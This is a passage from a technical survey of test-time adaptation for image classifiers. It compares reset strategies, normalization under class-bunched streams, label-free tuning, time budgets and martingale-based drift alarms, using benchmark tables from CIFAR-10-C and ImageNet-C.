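Lim and colleagues also tested ASR's reset rule without the method's other parts. With ROID, mean accuracy over the three levels was 33.9% without resets, 34.5% with fixed resets, 37.3% with ASR's reset rule alone and 38.3% with the complete method. Most of the gain comes from deciding when and where to reset. The complete method takes 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID.

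No single reset interval suits every method. When Lim and colleagues replaced ASR's trigger with a fixed schedule and kept its other parts, resetting every 20,000 steps gave the highest mean accuracy of the four intervals tested, 35.9%. Resetting every 1,000 steps, as RDumb does, gave 7.7%. Fixed resets can also reduce accuracy when conditions change at unpredictable times. On a version of CCC-Hard with random durations, they lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

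Full resets have a particular disadvantage when earlier conditions return, because the model has to learn them again. On a stream that repeats four hard ImageNet-C corruption types 20 times, ROID's accuracy averaged 38.0% without resets, 37.2% with fixed resets and 41.6% with ASR. With ASR, accuracy rose from 35.7% in the first cycle to 43.0% in the last, though some of this improvement may come from familiarity with particular pictures.

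### Resets triggered by drift

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, keeps RDumb's learning rule but resets when a statistic of the predictions changes sharply. One version uses the prediction entropy *H*. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of recent entropies and resets when

$$\frac{|H_t - \mu_t|}{\sigma_t} > 2.5.$$

Another version replaces the entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the current class probabilities differ from a reference distribution. It can detect a change in which classes the model favours even if its confidence stays the same. Each version can use full resets or soft resets, which move the weights only part of the way back to their source values.

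Mishra tested them on CCC-Medium, using one million images per run. The columns give accuracy in percent at each transition speed, which is the number of images per point on the path from one corruption type to the next.

| Method | 1,000 (fastest) | 2,000 | 5,000 (slowest) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 15.8 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| RDumb | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| Entropy, full resets | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
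| Entropy, soft resets | 40.2 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| Divergence, full resets | 42.7 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 43.8 |
| Divergence, soft resets | 43.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 41.7 |

The paper describes its gains as 2–3% in one place and 3–5% in another. Its results support gains of 2.6 points for entropy and 2.1 for divergence, both with full resets. Nearly all the gain comes from the fastest stream, where entropy with full resets beats RDumb by 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 on the slowest. Soft resets gain almost nothing on average.

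It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from detecting drift. If the entropies in a steady condition followed a normal distribution, they would cross the limit of 2.5 by chance in about 1.2% of checks. With one check per batch, that would cause a reset roughly every 80 batches without any drift, far more often than RDumb, which resets every 1,000. The paper does not give the number of resets. A useful control would be a model that resets equally often but at random times.

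RDumb++ and ASR also use different signals to decide when to reset. RDumb++ resets when entropy jumps, which can happen because the images have changed while the model is still sound. It also resets when entropy drops, such as when fog clears. ASR resets when predictions are concentrated on too few classes, which is a more direct symptom of a damaged model. The results on CCC cannot be used to rank the two methods, because Mishra used runs of one million images and Lim and colleagues used the full 7.5 million.

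### Why the 256-batch stream found no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha found no sign of collapse when TENT adapted for 256 batches without resets. They limit this finding to the length they tested and note that they did not try longer streams or streams of mixed severity. Other results suggest that 256 batches are too few:

| Stream | Images | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six CIFAR-10-C types, 256 batches | About 16,000 | TENT | No decline |
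| Abrupt CIFAR-10-C | 150,000 | TENT | Mostly behind batch statistics from the fourth type on |
| Gradual CIFAR-10-C, full steps | 1.35 million | TENT | Error of 20.4% to 30.7%; source model 24.7% |
| Abrupt ImageNet-C | 750,000 | ETA | No collapse |
| CCC-Medium | 7.5 million | ETA | Collapse to 1.1% accuracy |
| Abrupt CIFAR-10-C, repeated | 100 million | TENT | No collapse |

On the abrupt CIFAR-10-C stream, TENT still outperformed batch statistics after 30,000 images, almost twice as many as the 256-batch stream probably contains. On ImageNet-C, ETA needed about 200 steps to reach its best accuracy. A test of 256 batches therefore mainly covers the period in which adaptation helps.

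But length alone does not explain the table, because Press and colleagues found no collapse even after 100 million CIFAR-10-C images. Severity also matters, because a model counts as collapsed only when its error exceeds the source model's. On the abrupt stream, at severity 5, the source model has an error of 43.5% and TENT with resets 18.6%, so accumulated mistakes can raise TENT's error by almost 25 points before it counts as collapsed. On the gradual stream, the errors are 24.7% and 12.7%, so a rise of 12 points is enough. The same damaged model can therefore count as collapsed on the gradual stream but not on the abrupt one.

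This also helps to reconcile two findings that appear to conflict. Press and colleagues report that TENT's error did not rise to 90%, which is chance level, on a long version of the gradual CIFAR-10-C stream. That is compatible with the 30.7% error that Wang, Fink and colleagues measured, which is already worse than not adapting. A CIFAR-10-C test for collapse therefore needs both mild images and many updates. The 256-batch stream had neither, since it was short and used only severity 5.

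## Batch size, class order and tuning

Most tests on CIFAR-10-C feed the model shuffled batches of 200 images with the same corruption. These batches suit methods that recompute normalization statistics. On smaller batches, or when images of one class arrive together, these methods can do much worse than the unadapted model.

### A batch with only one class

A shuffled batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images has about 20 images of each class, give or take 4. The batch mean of an internal signal is therefore close to the mean over all classes, and it differs from the stored mean mostly because of the corruption. A batch of ten images has no images of a given class about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so its mean also depends on which classes it contains.

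Suppose a signal averages 4 on ships and 0 on every other class, with a standard deviation of 0.9 within each class. The table shows how different batches normalize the same two images.

| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Typical ship becomes | Typical frog becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −0.27 |
| Half ships, half frogs | 2 | 2.19 | 0.91 | −0.91 |
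| Only ships | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| Only frogs | 0 | 0.9 | – | 0 |

In the mixed batch, the signal clearly separates ships from frogs. In the single-class batches, a typical ship and a typical frog both become 0, so the later layers can no longer use this signal to tell them apart. The scale γ and shift β cannot restore the difference, because they map both zeros to the same value. Fog can also move a signal's mean, and the batch statistics cannot distinguish that change from one caused by a run of ships.

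A batch of one image always has a single class, so very small batches cause the same problem even in a shuffled stream. Mixing in the stored statistics, as Schneider and colleagues proposed, gives some protection. In *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested this mixture at severity 5 and measured an accuracy of 69.71% with single images and 79.05% with batches of 64, compared with 56.49% for the source model.

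### Streams with bunched classes

Real images often arrive in runs of the same class. A car's camera records mostly other cars on a highway and more pedestrians in a town. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) imitated this in *NOTE* by using a Dirichlet distribution to decide when the images of each class appear. The smaller the distribution's parameter δ, the more the images of a class bunch together.

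They tested a ResNet-18 at severity 5 with δ = 0.1, batches of 64 images and three random seeds. These are the mean errors in percent:

| Method | Shuffled stream | Bunched stream |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Batch statistics | 21.6 | 73.4 |
| TENT | 18.8 | 76.4 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 |

CoTTA has the lowest error on the shuffled stream but is far worse than the unadapted model on the bunched one. Most of the added error comes from normalization, since normalizing with batch statistics alone gives an error of 73.4% and the learning in TENT and CoTTA adds only two or three points.

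NOTE, the method of Gong and colleagues, normalizes each image separately. It compares the image's own mean μ̃ for a signal with the stored mean μ̄, and corrects the stored value only if the two differ by more than chance would explain:

$$\mu = \bar\mu + \psi\big(\tilde\mu - \bar\mu;\; \alpha s\big), \qquad s = \frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

Here *L* is the number of positions in the image at which the network computes the signal, and α is 4. The function ψ returns zero for differences smaller in size than αs and moves larger ones αs closer to zero. For example, with a stored mean of 2, a stored standard deviation of 2 and 64 positions, the threshold αs is 1. If an image has a mean of 1.5, the difference is below the threshold, so NOTE keeps the stored mean of 2. If the image's mean is 0.2, the difference is −1.8, which ψ reduces to −0.8, so NOTE lowers the mean from 2 to 1.2. It corrects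 the variance in a similar way.

NOTE also keeps a memory of 64 images, balanced by predicted class, and minimizes entropy on these images instead of the latest batch.

The comparison between NOTE and the other methods is uneven because Gong and colleagues trained NOTE's network with the new normalization layers from the start. With those layers alone, the network had an error of 24.6% on both streams, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary source model, so the layers account for most of the improvement. Someone who has only an already trained network with ordinary batch normalization cannot expect the same gain.

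Gong and colleagues found similar failures on driving images with natural frame order and computer-generated rain. The unadapted model had an error of 12.3%, compared with 35.4% for batch statistics and 39.6% for TENT. NOTE had an error of 10.9%, but its standard deviation over three runs was 3.6 points, so its lead over the unadapted model is uncertain.

### Correcting the output instead of the network

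Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, proposed LAME, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its output probabilities. It assumes that images with similar internal signals probably belong to the same class. If *q* is the network's output and *w*ᵢⱼ the similarity of images *i* and *j*, LAME repeats the update

$$z_{ik} \propto q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big)$$

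until the new probabilities *z* for each class *k* settle.

Suppose the network gives an image 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog". The image has one close neighbour, with *w* = 1, and the network gives that neighbour 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". One update multiplies the image's cat probability by e^0.9 and its dog probability by e^0.1. After rescaling, "cat" has 0.65 and the prediction changes to "cat".

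LAME helps when a batch has many images of the same class. In a shuffled batch, more of an image's neighbours belong to other classes. This explains why LAME slightly increased the error on the shuffled stream in Gong and colleagues' test. Boudiaf and colleagues report that LAME does not noticeably help on shuffled, class-balanced data.

### Bunched classes and changing corruptions together

Gong and colleagues kept the corruption type fixed while images of the same class arrived in runs. Yuan also used runs of the same class, but the stream passed through the fifteen corruption types at severity 5 without resetting the model. This test again used δ = 0.1 and batches of 64, but with the standard WideResNet-28 from RobustBench.

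| Method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Batch statistics | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| TENT | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| CoTTA | 83.2 | 52.2 |
| LAME | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |

On CIFAR-10-C, TENT started with an error of 74.3% on motion blur, close to the 73.2% error from using batch statistics alone. By the last corruption type, impulse noise, its error had reached 89.2%, almost the 90% expected from guessing. Normalization raises the error immediately, and learning adds to it over the stream.

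RoTTA, Yuan's method, also uses a class-balanced memory of 64 images but gives priority to recent images with confident predictions. It normalizes with slowly changing averages, where each update takes 5% from the images in memory and 95% from the old average. It then trains a student model to match a slowly changing teacher model, giving old images less weight. Without the slow averages, RoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 25.2% to 75.4%, the level of plain batch statistics. Without the memory, the error was 47.1%.

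NOTE did well on CIFAR-10-C, but on CIFAR-100-C its error was above 96% on each of the last five corruption types. In Gong and colleagues' own CIFAR-100-C test, which kept the corruption type fixed, NOTE's error was 47.0%, compared with 66.6% for its source model. The changing corruption types may explain the difference, but the two tests also used different networks and perhaps different learning rates. Gong and colleagues used 0.0001 for NOTE, while Yuan gives 0.001 as the general setting.

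### Using class order as evidence

NOTE and RoTTA try to undo the effects of class order. Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, instead use the order to improve predictions. Their method, OATTA, learns a table *A* of how often each class follows each other class. It multiplies the model's probabilities *q*ₜ by a forecast based on the previous image:

$$\pi_t = A^{T} p_{t-1}, \qquad p_t(k) \propto q_t(k)\,\pi_t(k).$$

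Suppose the last image is known to be a ship, and the next image has a 90% chance of being the same class, with the other 10% split evenly among the other nine. The model gives "airplane" 0.6, "ship" 0.3 and the other classes combined 0.1. OATTA multiplies the ship probability by 0.9 and the rest by 0.011, which raises "ship" to about 97% after normalization. This corrects the model's prediction if the image is another ship, but makes it wrong if the image is an airplane.

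To limit such mistakes in shuffled streams, an optional gate checks whether the forecast has recently matched the model's outputs better than the class frequencies alone. If it has not, OATTA moves back towards the model's own prediction. Kim and colleagues tested the gated version on resampled CIFAR-10 test sets, with five base predictors and ten random orders:

| Chance that the next image has the same class | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
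|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in accuracy (points) | −0.25 | +0.64 | +1.57 | +3.73 | +6.35 |

Without the gate, the gain at 98% was 12.23 points, but accuracy on a random stream fell by 3.92.

Kim and colleagues recommend including such a method by default, because its losses on random streams were not statistically significant. Their results still suggest a small loss of accuracy. With ten classes, a 10% chance of repeating a class is the same as random order, so they tested random order twice. All five predictors lost accuracy both times, by at most 0.35 points, which may be acceptable if runs of one class are common.

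OATTA also needs a reasonably accurate model, since it learns the class order from the model's predictions. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, its gain rose with the base model's accuracy, and a line fitted to the fifteen corruption types crossed zero gain at 48.2% accuracy. The standard WideResNet-28 is below that threshold on five of the fifteen types, including all three kinds of noise. The exact threshold may differ for that network, since Kim and colleagues used a ResNet-18.

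### Choosing settings without labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as a learning rate, but users of a deployed model have no labels for comparing them. Tuning the settings on the benchmark's labels therefore produces higher accuracy than a user would get. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) note in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* that most papers list their final settings without explaining how they were chosen.

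*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) benchmarked ten methods, each with the settings that performed best according to the test labels. This shows what each method could achieve, and even then none handled every common kind of shift. But it favours methods with more settings to tune, because they get more chances to fit the test set.

Cygert and colleagues measured how much the choice of settings matters. They tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum for most methods, and eight more for EATA and its successor SAR, which have extra settings. They used batches of ten images and ran each test three times. The table shows accuracy in percent when they chose the settings in five ways:

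| Data set and method | All test labels | 100 test labels | Accuracy on source images | Best settings on another data set | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | 60.16 | 59.17 | 59.93 | 59.56 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-100-C, EATA | 62.44 | 61.95 | 61.78 | 61.86 | 21.01 |
| CIFAR-100-C, SAR | 60.01 | 59.26 | 59.47 | 45.65 | 11.68 |
| CIFAR-100-C, MEMO | 61.28 | 60.87 | 60.66 | 61.08 | 61.03 |
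| ImageNet-C, TENT | 31.37 | 30.29 | 27.98 | 31.08 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet-C, EATA | 35.98 | 32.25 | 28.87 | 14.60 | 1.96 |

On ImageNet-C, EATA beats TENT by 4.6 points when all the test labels are available for tuning, but loses to it by 16.5 points with the best settings from CIFAR-100-C. EATA's settings are particularly hard to transfer, as in the August 2026 test, because its similarity limit depends on the number of classes.

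Choosing the settings that give the lowest entropy works very badly for TENT, EATA and SAR, because these methods already minimize entropy and a collapsed model can have the lowest entropy. Boudiaf and colleagues saw the same failure in class-sorted batches. Entropy fell with all three learning rates they tried, but accuracy collapsed with two of them, and they could not tell which two from the entropy curves alone.

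MEMO, which adapts to each image separately and then resets, was the only method that worked with every way of choosing settings. Because nothing carries over to the next image, the errors from a bad setting cannot build up. However, MEMO was about ten times slower than the other methods.

A hundred labels were usually enough to get within one point of the best accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the standard error on 100 images is about 5 points, which is too large to separate two good settings reliably but small enough to easily reject one with 5% accuracy. Most of the benefit of tuning therefore comes from avoiding settings that collapse.

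Settings that work on a short stream can fail on a long one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream ten times, TENT reached 60.36% accuracy with the best settings but only 28.68% with settings from another data set.

Boudiaf and colleagues found an equally strong dependence on the type of stream. They tuned TENT on one of twelve ImageNet-based scenarios at a time and tested it on the others. The scenarios differed in shift, class frequencies and image order. In the worst case, TENT's accuracy was 66 points below the unadapted model's.

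Researchers have tried to limit the use of test labels for tuning. Yu and colleagues chose their settings on Gaussian noise and used them for all fifteen corruption types. This is better than tuning on every type, but Gaussian noise still counts towards the final score. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing settings on ImageNet-C's four validation types and then testing on other data sets.

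Unequal tuning can also bias a comparison. Yu and colleagues tried fewer settings for slow methods such as CoTTA. In their tests with batches of 64, EATA reached 81.51% accuracy and CoTTA 80.67%, whereas CoTTA scored higher in the abrupt-stream results. The two sets of results also used different batch sizes and streams, so the smaller search for CoTTA is only one possible reason for the reversal.

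### The source model

Boudiaf and colleagues tuned each method on one ResNet-50 and then applied the same settings to other networks. The table gives the mean accuracy over seven ImageNet-based and video tests, with batches of 16 images.

| Source model | No adaptation | TENT | LAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original release | 52.07 | 49.74 | 55.70 |
| ResNet-50, Torchvision release | 53.39 | 28.54 | 57.74 |
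| ResNet-50, trained with SimCLR | 47.68 | 37.00 | 51.46 |
| Vision transformer | 67.69 | 54.00 | 71.22 |

The first two networks have the same design and similar accuracy, but TENT lowers accuracy by 2.3 points on the first and 24.9 on the second. A result for "TENT on ResNet-50" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the exact weights. LAME raises accuracy by about four points on each of the four networks, probably because it has no learning rate and doesn't change the weights.

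*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* also recommends testing adaptation on the most robust models available, because those are the ones practitioners would want to improve.

### Corruption order and repeated runs

Yuan repeated the bunched CIFAR-10-C test with ten orders of corruption types. TENT's mean error was 82.3%, compared with 86.0% in the original order. RoTTA's lead over NOTE shrank from 5.9 points to 4.3. RoTTA still ranked ahead, but a change of this size could reverse many published differences of a point or less.

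How much a difference in results means also depends on the number of runs. For normally distributed results with a standard deviation of *s*, a 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±2.5*s* with three runs and ±0.7*s* with ten. TENT's standard deviation in Gong and colleagues' bunched test was 2.7 points, which gives an interval of ±6.7 points with three runs and would give ±1.9 with ten.

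A reported standard deviation is hard to interpret unless the paper states what changed between runs. In Gong and colleagues' test, even the unadapted model's error varied by 1.1 points on both streams, which suggests that they retrained the network for each seed. The error of Yu and colleagues' unadapted model did not vary, because they used a single downloaded network. They also fixed the order of the images, so their small standard deviations leave out two important sources of variation, network training and image order.

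### Time per image

Most benchmarks supply the next batch only after a model has finished adapting, but a camera keeps producing images while the model adapts. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) therefore used a stream with a constant speed, so that slower methods adapt on fewer images. Under this rule, SHOT, a method from 2020, outperformed SAR, a method from 2023.

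Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, criticize the details of that test. If a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds, a method that takes 110 milliseconds skips every second batch, just like one that takes 200. They let the newest batch wait in a buffer, so the faster of the two methods can process about 91% of the batches. They also count skipped batches as wrong, whereas Alfarra and colleagues let an unadapted model classify them. The score is then

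$$U = \alpha\,\bar a,$$

where α is the share of batches that the method processes and ā is its accuracy on them.

Under this rule, even a small delay can cancel the gain from learning. At severity 5, Guha Majumdar and Saha measured 79.56% accuracy with batch statistics and 81.42% with TENT. At those accuracies, if the batch-statistics method keeps up with the stream, TENT must process more than 79.56/81.42 = 97.7% of the batches to stay ahead.

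To cover other applications, Sreeram and colleagues also tested a gradual penalty for late answers and a fixed budget for total adaptation time. They compared nine methods under 16 time constraints on each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types. CMF, the method that won most often without time limits, lost in 211 of the resulting 240 comparisons.

Methods that avoid gradient updates need less computation. Kim and colleagues estimate that TENT roughly triples the computation per image, while OATTA adds about 700 arithmetic operations to the 3.8 billion that a ResNet-50 needs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Not Every Correction Helps* that their method, GAIN, runs 15.9 times as fast as a representative method that updates the network. GAIN leaves the network frozen and uses statistics from earlier images to propose a correction to each prediction. It then estimates how much the correction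 would help and applies all, part or none of it.

### A reporting checklist

To let another group reproduce a result, a paper should report:

1. The exact source weights, the training method and the accuracy on clean images.
2. The corruption types, severities and step lengths, every order tested, and the order of photographs and classes within each step, including δ if the classes come in runs.
3. The batch size, the number of updates per batch, and whether the model predicts before or after it learns from an image.
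4. Any resets, and any data the method uses besides the stream.
5. All final settings, the number of combinations tried for each method, and the images and labels used to choose among them.
6. The number of runs, the spread of the results, and whether the source model, the image order or only the method's random choices changed between runs.
7. The hardware, memory use and time per image, with the time before and after each prediction listed separately.

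To show when a method does harm, it should also include:

1. Results for the unadapted model and for plain batch statistics on exactly the same stream.
2. The error in every condition, the number of conditions in which the method is worse than the unadapted model, and the largest loss.
3. Results with unchanged settings on shuffled and bunched classes, on small batches and on a much longer stream.
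4. The error and the share of predictions for each class over time, so that a late collapse is visible.

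## Testing drift alarms and prediction sets

A drift alarm monitors a classifier and reports when its inputs stop resembling clean images. Many alarms need no labels, because they track a single number for each image, usually the entropy of the classifier's prediction. To test such an alarm, a researcher freezes the classifier and sets aside clean images as a reference. The alarm then receives a stream that starts with other clean images and switches to corrupted ones at a point that only the researcher knows.

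### False alarms and detection delay

Let *t*₀ be the number of clean images before the shift, and τ the position of the image at which the alarm goes off. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, ask two things of an alarm:

$$\mathbb{P}(\tau < \infty \mid \text{no shift}) \le \alpha \qquad\text{and a short delay}\qquad \tau - t_0.$$

The false-alarm rate is the probability that the alarm ever goes off in a stream without a shift, however long the stream. The detection delay is the number of images between the start of the shift and the alarm. A missed shift has an infinite delay, so Liu and colleagues report medians, which stay finite as long as the alarm catches more than half of the shifts. An older criterion sets only a minimum average time until a false alarm, which allows one to occur eventually.

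Simply repeating an ordinary statistical test doesn't control the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an operator runs it on 50 independent clean batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this problem with a standard confidence bound that allows a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but soon exceeded 10% when they checked it continuously.

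### The start of a slow drift

On a slow ramp, the delay depends on whether the shift is said to start at the first damaged image or at the first image where the classifier is no longer good enough. Suppose an operator requires at least 75% accuracy. Guha Majumdar and Saha's fixed network averages 86.9%, 81.3% and 74.9% at severities 1 to 3, so it becomes unacceptable only at severity 3. The table shows three possible alarms in a stream of 1,000 clean images followed by 1,000 at each severity.

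| Alarm at image | Severity | Images since the first damage | Relative to the fall below 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1 | 400 | 1,600 early |
| 2,600 | 2 | 1,600 | 400 early |
| 3,200 | 3 | 2,200 | 200 late |

The alarm at image 1,400 responds to a real change, but accuracy is still almost 12 points above the minimum. The warning is useful if the corruption keeps getting worse, but a nuisance if it stops at severity 1. The alarm at image 3,200 is slow by the usual definition of delay, but it comes soon after accuracy falls below the minimum.

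The averages also hide differences between corruption types. Brightness, for example, does little harm even at severity 3, so a tester needs to find the harmful severity for each type.

### A betting martingale, step by step

Several recent alarms treat monitoring as a gambling game with play money. Bar and colleagues play it as follows:

1. Before the stream starts, they record the entropies of the classifier's predictions on a set of clean images.
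2. For each new image, they compute its rank *u*, the share of clean entropies at or below its own. Without a shift, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Before seeing *u*, they choose a bet ε between −2 and 2. A positive bet wins if *u* is above 0.5, and a negative one wins if it is below.
4. They update the wealth *S*, which starts at 1:
$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\big[1 + \varepsilon_t\,(u_t - 0.5)\big].$$
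5. They raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

Without a shift, *u* averages 0.5, so the expected factor in the fourth step is 1 whatever the bet. The wealth is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α. For α = 0.05, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20.

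Suppose ε is always 1 and a strong corruption raises every rank to 0.8. The wealth then grows by a factor of 1.3 per image and passes 20 after 12 images. If a faint corruption raises every rank only to 0.55, the factor is 1.05 and the wealth takes 62 images to pass 20. Real ranks vary from image to image, which slows the growth further.

A constant bet is slow to detect a shift that comes late. With ε = 1, a few lucky streams keep the average wealth at 1, but wealth in a typical clean stream shrinks by about 4.4% per image. After 1,000 clean images, the strong corruption would need 184 images to trigger the alarm instead of 12. Bar and colleagues therefore learn ε from earlier ranks, so that it stays near zero on clean images and grows when the ranks begin to skew in one direction.

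### How POEM steers adaptation

POEM (Protected Online Entropy Matching), the adaptation method of Bar and colleagues, uses the same bet to decide how to change the model. It reads the betting factor as an estimate of how much more common a rank has become. If the factor for a rank is 1.3, POEM assumes that the rank is now 1.3 times as common as on clean images. Adding up the factors from 0 to *u* gives the estimated share of current images with a rank of at most *u*:

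$$Q(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon u^2 + \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)u.$$

POEM then looks up the clean entropy with rank *Q*(*u*) and adjusts the scales and shifts of the normalization layers to move the prediction's entropy towards it. With ε = 1 and *u* = 0.9, *Q* is 0.855, so POEM makes the prediction slightly more confident. With ε = 0, *Q*(*u*) equals *u* and the model doesn't change. A negative ε makes the model less confident, which entropy minimization cannot do. POEM also ignores images with very high entropy and waits for 100 images before its first update, so that the update is based on some evidence.

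On clean ImageNet images, TENT raised the calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 0.024 to 0.089, while POEM left it at 0.024. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with one image per batch, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, compared with 64.14% for EATA. POEM was much less consistent on the ResNet-50, where it averaged 38.90%, barely above EATA's 38.63%. On snow it lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 40.30% to 21.59%, so a model can match the clean entropies and still make more mistakes than before.

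The wealth is also easy to misread, because a huge value is overwhelming evidence that the inputs have changed but doesn't measure how many predictions are wrong. When Bar and colleagues ran an unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C brightness at severity 1, one of the mildest conditions, the wealth climbed to as much as 10²⁰⁰. With POEM switched on, it levelled off because the entropies again resembled those on clean images. Bar and colleagues also warn that a change in class frequencies could trigger their monitor and start needless adaptation even without corruption.

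### Harmful and harmless drift

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should ignore changes that leave a model's performance intact. They tested betting martingales on simulated points from two overlapping classes, using a classifier designed for a stream in which 25% of the points belong to class 1. They then changed that percentage in steps:

| Drift | Share of class 1 | Size of each step | Points per step |
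|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and harmless | 10% to 45% | 5 points | 75 |
| Slow and harmful | 50% to 85% | 5 points | 75 |
| Fast and harmful | 10% to 90% | 20 points | 150 |

The martingales consistently detected only the fast drift. They behaved much the same on the two slow drifts, even though only one of these harmed the classifier and the martingales' scores used the true labels. One reason is that these martingales compare each point with all earlier points in the stream, so a slow drift gradually becomes part of what new points are compared with.

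The fast drift covers 80 percentage points in total and each slow drift only 35, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of speed. It also simulates a label shift, so its detection rates would not carry over to image corruption, although a slow rise in corruption could go undetected against a growing comparison pool in the same way.

To separate harmful from harmless changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas track errors directly, which requires true labels for at least some of the stream. Their alarm goes off when

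$$L_t > U + \text{tolerance},$$

where *U* is an upper confidence bound on the error rate on clean images and *L*ₜ is a lower confidence bound on the average error rate in the stream so far. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the stream keeps drifting.

On a ramp, however, an average over the whole stream reacts slowly. If the stream in the earlier example continues through severity 5, again with 1,000 images per severity, the fixed network's accuracy falls to 56.5%, but its average since the start is still 77.0%. If severity 5 persists, the average takes about 650 more images to fall below 75%.

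Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test instead whether the expected loss has exceeded its limit at any time. They also bet, but on the revealed errors. For a tolerated error rate of 25%, the wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big[1 + \lambda_i\,(z_i - 0.25)\big],$$

where *z* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and λ is the bet. If the true error rate is *p*, the best constant bet makes the logarithm of the wealth grow on average by

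$$p\ln\frac{p}{0.25} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.75}$$

per image. Dividing ln 20 by this growth gives a rough number of labels needed for an alarm at α = 0.05:

| Severity | Error of the fixed network | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.08% | About 1.8 million |
| 4 | 32.36% | About 220 |
| 5 | 43.51% | About 37 |

At severity 3, the network's accuracy is only 0.08 percentage points below the 75% minimum, so even a monitor that receives every label could not confirm the violation in a realistic time. An operator who needs a timely alarm has to set the minimum somewhat above the lowest accuracy they can accept.

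### Alarms with few clean reference images

Comparing each image with a growing pool works less well after the shift, because corrupted images enter the pool. A fixed set of clean images avoids this, but if the 20 reference images happen to have unusually low entropies, clean images in the stream will keep ranking high and the gambler will win without any shift.

An earlier method by Shaer and colleagues, the conditional conformal test martingale (CCTM), charges each bet a fee for this uncertainty. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the fee by calculating the exact probability of each rank. With *n* reference images there are *n* + 1 possible ranks, and without a shift

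$$\mathbb{P}(\text{next rank} = j \mid \text{earlier ranks}) = \frac{1 + N_j}{n + t},$$

where *N*ⱼ is the number of earlier stream images with rank *j* and *t* is the position of the next image. With four reference images, the first image has a 1/5 chance of each rank. If it gets the top rank, the next image has a 2/6 chance of the top rank and a 1/6 chance of each other rank, because the first result suggests that the top gap is wide. Bets against these probabilities are fair even with a tiny reference set.

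They tested the method on CIFAR-10-C with the prediction entropies of a ResNet-20. Each trial used 20, 30 or 50 clean reference images and a stream of 5,000 other photographs, all corrupted at severity 5. With fifteen corruption types and ten random splits, this gave 150 trials per reference size. The table shows how many images each alarm needed to detect 80% of the shifts:

| Alarm | 20 reference images | 30 | 50 |
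|---|---|---|---|
| Order bet | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Order and dispersion bets combined | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Growing comparison pool | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| CCTM | Not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

CCTM's correction for a finite reference set explains its poor results. The correction equals √(ln 40 / 2*n*) on the rank scale, which is 0.30 for 20 reference images and 0.19 for 50. The average rank in the corrupted stream must therefore exceed 0.80 with 20 images, or 0.69 with 50, before a bet on higher entropy produces a gain. The correction would be small with thousands of reference images, so this test covers the conditions in which CCTM is weakest.

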